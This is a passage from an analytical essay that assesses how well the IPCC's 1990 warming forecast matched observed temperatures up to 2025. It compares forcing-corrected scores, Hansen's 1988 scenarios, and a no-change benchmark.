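Business-as-Usual meant that countries would take few or no steps to limit emissions. They would depend heavily on coal and keep clearing tropical forests until none were left. Only some would comply with the Montreal Protocol, the treaty to limit CFCs, which damage the ozone layer and trap heat. For three other paths, with increasingly strict controls, the IPCC forecast warming of about 0.2, just above 0.1 and about 0.1°C per decade. It didn't say how probable any of the four paths was. But it did not consider Business-as-Usual extreme, because countries'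 own forecasts added up to carbon dioxide and methane emissions 10 to 20% higher by 2025 than on that path.

### The first twenty years

The climate scientists David Frame and Dáithí Stone tested the forecast in 2012. They halved the 1.1°C of warming expected by 2030 to get 0.55°C by 2010, with a range of 0.35 to 0.75°C. The observed warming was 0.35°C in one dataset and 0.39°C in another, according to *Research pair finds global warming matched predictions from 1990* (2012), a news report on Phys.org. Both figures are about two-thirds of the central estimate.

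To test whether natural variation could explain the shortfall, Frame and Stone took simulations with constant outside influences from 24 climate models and cut them into 587 segments of 21 years. Temperature changes within the segments had a 90% range of about ±0.19°C, according to dana1981 (2012), in *Add Frame and Stone to the List of Papers Validating IPCC Warming*, a post on Skeptical Science.

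If natural variation follows a bell curve, that range implies a standard deviation of 0.116°C. If the underlying warming was exactly 0.55°C, the chance of observing 0.39°C or less would be about 8%, and the chance of observing 0.35°C or less about 4%. Natural variation could explain the shortfall, but only if it had lowered temperatures by an unusually large amount.

The same figures count much more heavily against a forecast of no warming. The likelihood ratio favours 0.55°C over zero by about 22 to 1 with the lower observation and by about 110 to 1 with the higher one. By 2010 the 1990 forecast was well supported relative to one of no warming, even though its central estimate looked too high.

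Whether the outcome fell inside the forecast range depends on which version the judge uses. Both observations are within Frame and Stone's range of 0.35 to 0.75°C, though one is exactly at the lower limit. But the rates in the summary, 0.2 to 0.5°C per decade, give 0.4 to 1.0°C over two decades, and both observations are just below that. A judge who had not chosen a version beforehand could report either a hit or a miss.

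Phys.org reported that the results fit "almost perfectly" after an adjustment for natural variation, which is too generous. Frame and Stone were more careful, writing that nobody could be certain the prediction was accurate for the right reasons, according to The Conversation. The same article lists the collapse of the Soviet Union, the eruption of Pinatubo and the rise of China as events the 1990 forecast had not foreseen. Frame and Stone thought the forecast did well despite these omissions because greenhouse gases outweigh other influences over twenty years.

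They also ran a simple climate model, similar to the one behind the 1990 forecast, with the actual increase in greenhouse gases. In the post, dana1981 considers this the fairest comparison, because greenhouse gases had grown about 20% more slowly than under Business-as-Usual, and attributes part of the difference to the Montreal Protocol and the Soviet collapse.

### Correcting for a condition that failed

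When a conditional forecast misses, the fault may lie in the physics or in the assumed conditions, which is Duhem's problem again. Hausfather and colleagues tried to separate the two for forecasts tested up to 2017. They compared how much warming each model produced for a given change in *forcing*, the extra energy that greenhouse gases and other influences trap, in watts per square metre:

implied TCR = F₂ₓ × ΔT / ΔF

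Here ΔT is the change in temperature, ΔF is the change in forcing from human causes, and F₂ₓ is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide, which they set at 3.7 watts per square metre. TCR stands for transient climate response, the warming expected by the time gradually rising carbon dioxide has doubled. The judge calculates TCR once from the forecast and once from observations, then compares the two.

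The 1990 forecast assumed that forcing would grow 55% faster than the best estimate of its actual growth. For illustration, suppose that forcing grew by 0.40 watts per square metre per decade and the forecast assumed 0.62. A forecast of 0.30°C per decade then implies a TCR of 3.7 × 0.30 / 0.62, or 1.8°C. Observed warming of 0.20°C per decade implies 3.7 × 0.20 / 0.40, or 1.85°C. The forecast warming rate was 50% higher than the observed rate, but the model's response to forcing was almost the same as the real climate's.

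A shortcut is to divide the forecast by 1.55, which gives a central estimate of 0.19°C per decade and a range of 0.13 to 0.32°C. The observed trend from 1990 to 2017 was about 0.20°C per decade.

Hausfather and colleagues gave each projection a score in which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than predicting no change. The 1990 forecast scored 0.63 before the correction (range 0.29 to 0.87), so its error was about 37% of a no-change forecast's error. After the correction it scored 0.86 (range 0.68 to 0.99). The uncertainty is large in both cases.

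The 1990 forecast was consistent with observations both before the correction, when ten of the 17 projections were, and after it, when 14 were. A projection counted as consistent if the 95% margin on the difference between forecast and observation included zero, so an imprecise comparison made the test easier to pass. The IPCC's 2007 projection was left out because ten years of results were too few. Even with 16 years of results, the 2001 projection had a score that could lie anywhere from 0.15 to 0.98.

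The correction can also lower a forecast's score. In 1970 the climatologist J. Murray Mitchell published a projection that matched the warming up to 2000 almost perfectly, scoring 0.91. After the correction it scored 0.41 and no longer counted as consistent. His model was too sensitive, but he had assumed too little forcing, and the two errors had cancelled.

One weakness of dividing the forecast by all the forcing it assumed is that this can excuse a mistake in physics along with the failed condition. In 1990 the IPCC calculated the forcing from carbon dioxide by multiplying the logarithm of its increase by 6.3. Research published in 1998 lowered that number to 5.35, as a reader pointed out under the dana1981 post. The IPCC would therefore have overestimated the forcing from carbon dioxide by about 18% even if it had predicted the amount of gas perfectly. This error probably explains only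 a minor part of the 55%, but a strict judge would hold the IPCC responsible for it.

### Where the correction works and where it fails

Hansen's three scenarios of 1988 are a good test of the correction, because they all came from the same model. A perfect correction would lead to the same verdict on the model's physics for all three.

| Projection | Growth in forcing, compared with observed | Score before correction | Score after correction |
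|---|---|---|---|
| Hansen, Scenario A | 97% faster | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| Hansen, Scenario B | 27% faster | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| Hansen, Scenario C | Almost no growth after 2000 | 0.66 | 0.28 |
| IPCC, 1990 | 55% faster | 0.63 | 0.86 |

Scenarios A and B both score considerably higher after the correction. Scenario B projected about 54% more warming than occurred by 2017. Its carbon dioxide was close to the actual level, but it assumed too much methane and too many halocarbons, the family of gases that includes CFCs. Correcting for this by dividing 1.54 by 1.27 leaves an excess of about 21%, small enough for Hausfather and colleagues to count the result as consistent with observations.

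Scenario A's score implies that it projected about 62% too much warming. But its forcing grew almost twice as fast as the real forcing, so dividing warming by forcing, as before, makes the model appear to warm about 18% too little. The same model therefore looks too sensitive in one scenario and not sensitive enough in another. This is partly because the oceans warm slowly, so when forcing rises very fast, the temperature lags further behind it and the ratio of warming to forcing is too low.

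In Scenario C the lag has the opposite effect, and the correction fails. Drastic cuts in emissions kept forcing roughly constant after 2000, but the simulated world kept warming as the oceans responded to the earlier increase. The formula divides all of this warming by a small change in forcing, which makes the model look far too sensitive. Before the correction, Scenario C had the best score of the three.

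Schmidt, posting as Gavin (2019), acknowledges in *How good have climate models been at truly predicting the future?* that the correction does not work well for Scenario C. He adds that it isn't obvious how to make the correction, because some influences warm the planet more efficiently than others and the actual forcing is uncertain, mainly due to air pollution. He thinks these problems make little difference for forecasts in which forcing rises fairly steadily. The 1990 forecast is of this kind, so the correction should be more reliable for it than for Scenario C.

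### The trend to 2025

The judge can now add eight more years of data. The table gives straight-line fits to yearly temperatures from NOAA's *Global Time Series*, extended with NOAA's more recent figures. The margins allow for a correlation of about 0.3 between one year's noise and the next year's.

| Period | Observed trend (°C per decade) | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1990–2010 | 0.19 | ±0.08 |
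| 1990–2017 | 0.20 | ±0.06 |
| 1990–2025 | 0.23 | ±0.05 |

The 2025 trend is inside the forecast range, close to the bottom, with a margin of error from 0.18 to 0.28°C per decade. The central estimate of 0.30 is about three standard errors too high. But the forecast for 2030 implies an unrounded rate of 0.275, which is right at the upper edge of the margin. A judge can therefore be confident that warming was slower than 0.30, but much less confident that it was slower than 0.275.

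These margins are also probably slightly too small, because the scatter of yearly temperatures around a line does not always reflect slow natural swings. The simulations that Frame and Stone used imply a 95% margin of about ±0.11 for the first period instead of ±0.08.

The latest trend is steeper partly because of events near its start and end. The Pinatubo eruption cooled 1992 and 1993, and El Niño added about 0.1°C to the temperatures of 2023 and 2024, according to the Climatic Research Unit's *Global Temperature 2025*. Each probably raises the trend by about 0.01°C per decade. Single years have little effect on a trend over so long a period, and leaving out the relatively cool years 2021 and 2022 would raise it only to 0.24°C per decade. The second decimal place is uncertain because NOAA's older and newer figures come from different versions of its record. But the choice of dataset shouldn't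 matter much, since the Climatic Research Unit finds very strong agreement among seven datasets over the past 50 years.

The IPCC's other figure, about 1°C of warming by 2025, gives a similar result. The fitted line rises by 0.80°C between 1990 and 2025. The difference between the 1990 and 2025 temperatures is 0.72°C, and the difference between the 1988–1990 and 2023–2025 averages is 0.84°C. The forecast was too high by each measure. At the rate it implied, warming would have reached 0.80°C by 2018, about seven years earlier than it did.

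The rise in the trend since 2017 has brought the observations closer to the forecast. The rise could reflect an acceleration in warming, which climate scientists still debate, but it doesn't show that the forecast was right. The 55% correction applies only up to 2017, and a judge would need new estimates of forcing to extend it to 2025.

### Compared with no change

Green, Armstrong and Soon (2009), two forecasting researchers and an astrophysicist, published the most sceptical test of the forecast in *Validity of climate change forecasting for public policy decision making*. They argued that governments should rely on a forecast only if it clearly beats a simple benchmark. Their benchmark was a forecast of no change in temperature. When they used each year's temperature since 1850 to forecast later years, the average error was only 0.18°C at 20 years and 0.24°C at 50 years. They concluded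 that even perfect forecasts would be unlikely to help policymakers much.

They then tested a rate of 0.03°C per year from the IPCC's 1992 update. Each ratio in the table is the IPCC rate's total error divided by the benchmark's, so a ratio below 1 means the IPCC rate had the smaller error.

| Test | Ratio of errors |
|---|---|
| 1992–2008, starting from 1991 | 0.98 |
| 1992–2008, starting from each year in turn | 0.84 |
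| 1851–1975, starting from each year in turn | 7.67 |

The first two tests are fair, though short. They suggest that by 2008 the forecast had been hardly more accurate than a forecast of no change. The first result depends heavily on 1991, a fairly warm year just before Pinatubo's cooling took hold. With satellite measurements instead, the ratios were 1.82 and 0.95.

The third test produces the most striking number but is the weakest evidence. Green and colleagues wanted a longer record, so they supposed that scientists in 1850 had forecast the IPCC's rate of 0.3°C per decade. But the IPCC had forecast that rate for the emissions of the late twentieth century and after, when greenhouse gases were increasing much faster than in the nineteenth century, so this test doesn't evaluate the forecast the IPCC made.

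Enough time has now passed to tell the two forecasts apart. By 2025 the trend line through the observations had risen by 0.80°C, so the forecast of "no change" was wrong by 0.80°C and the IPCC's forecast of 1°C was wrong by 0.20°C. On the 1990–2025 trend, the scoring method of Hausfather and colleagues gives the IPCC a score of roughly 0.7 if its forecast was 0.30°C per decade and 0.8 if it was 0.275°C.

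Green and colleagues also made their own forecast, that the temperature in every remaining year of the century would be within 0.5°C of its 2008 level. In NOAA's record, 2008 was 0.54°C above the twentieth-century average, so the upper limit was 1.04°C. The year 2016 came within a hundredth of a degree of that limit. The forecast was meant to hold for more than 90 years but failed after 15, when 2023 reached 1.19°C. The next two years were also above the limit, at 1.29°C in 2024 and 1.17°C in 2025.

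"No change" is an easy benchmark to beat in a warming world. A slightly harder one, which anyone could have calculated in 1990, extends the warming of the previous century. The IPCC put that at 0.3 to 0.6°C per hundred years. Continuing at that rate gives only 0.1 to 0.2°C by 2025, and the 1990 forecast was much closer to the observed warming.

A forecaster who extended only the warming trend since about 1975 would probably have done at least as well as the IPCC. But in 1990 that trend was only about 15 years old, and a 15-year trend has a margin of error of at least ±0.12°C per decade. Without a physical reason to expect the warming to continue, the forecaster would have had little basis for choosing the recent trend over the slower trend of the whole century.

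### The forecast that policymakers needed

Critics of the forecast can accept all these calculations and still object to the correction. Pielke has long argued that the IPCC's 1990 forecast and Hansen's 1988 forecast both overshot. In a comment under Schmidt's post, he said the study by Hausfather and colleagues confirmed that Hansen's forecasts "ran hot". He called the overshoot useful evidence about how well models predict, though he didn't blame Hansen for failing to predict emissions.

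A judge who corrects a forecast afterwards also has some choice of method. Frame and Stone's comparison allowed for greenhouse gases alone, which had grown about 20% more slowly than assumed. Reducing the central estimate by that much gives 0.24°C per decade. Hausfather and colleagues included all human influences, and their figure of 55% gives 0.19°C. The periods differ slightly. Both corrections seem reasonable, but only the second brings the forecast down to the trend observed by 2017. That close match would be more impressive if the IPCC had specified the method of correction in 1990.

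The larger objection is that the correction can't make the original number more useful to policymakers. The IPCC gave them best estimates because, it wrote, they wanted clear guidance. A government planning sea defences needed to know how much the world would warm, whatever the cause. The IPCC's four scenarios together covered a wide range of outcomes, but without a probability for each scenario, no one could combine them into a single forecast.

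Defenders reply that the IPCC never claimed to know what people would emit. Another commenter under Schmidt's post compared Hansen's scenarios to a doctor's advice about smoking. The doctor estimates the risk of cancer for someone who smokes nothing, one pack a day or two. If the patient then smokes a pack and a half, that doesn't make the estimates wrong. Checking them means comparing patients' risks with how much they actually smoked.

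The comparison is a good one, and the excuse passes most of the tests for blaming a failed condition. The IPCC stated the condition at the outset, records other than temperature show that it failed, and the failure was large enough to explain the miss. The excuse does not cover the part of the excess forcing that came from the IPCC's own formula for carbon dioxide. The comparison is also imperfect because patients choose how much to smoke, whereas a single government in 1990 could not choose the world's emissions. A government needed a conditional forecast to decide whether to support controls and an unconditional one to prepare for what was coming, but the IPCC provided only the conditional one.

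### Three verdicts

The central estimate of 0.30°C per decade was too high as a prediction of what would happen. The observed trend to 2025 is about 0.23°C per decade, so the estimate overstated it by about 30%. It was still far better than predicting no change. The estimate remains untested as a forecast of warming under Business-as-Usual, because emissions didn't follow that path.

The range only just contains the trend to 2025, and by the rates in the summary it narrowly missed the warming to 2010. We can learn little about calibration from either result, because the IPCC never said how often it expected to miss. The range of 0.2 to 0.5°C was still informative, because it excluded little or no warming. But the IPCC had not designed it to cover a failure of the emissions path, so it was partly luck that the range contained the uncorrected outcome.

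The observed warming supports the physics behind the 1990 forecast. Given the forcing that occurred, the forecast implies about 0.19°C of warming per decade up to 2017, and the observed rate was 0.20°C. This agreement is strong evidence against the idea that greenhouse gases have little effect. It is weaker evidence that the model had the right climate sensitivity, because the real forcing is uncertain and a somewhat more or less sensitive model would have fitted too. The agreement also covers only the global average temperature, and the IPCC had little confidence in its regional forecasts.

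The forecast of 1.1°C by 2030 still has a few years to go. If the trend since 1990 continues, the world will have warmed by about 0.92°C by then. Even if the rate from 2025 is 0.35°C per decade, near the higher of the disputed estimates of the present rate, the total would be only about 0.98°C. An El Niño could raise individual years to 1.1°C, so anyone judging the forecast should decide now whether to use a single year, an average or a trend.
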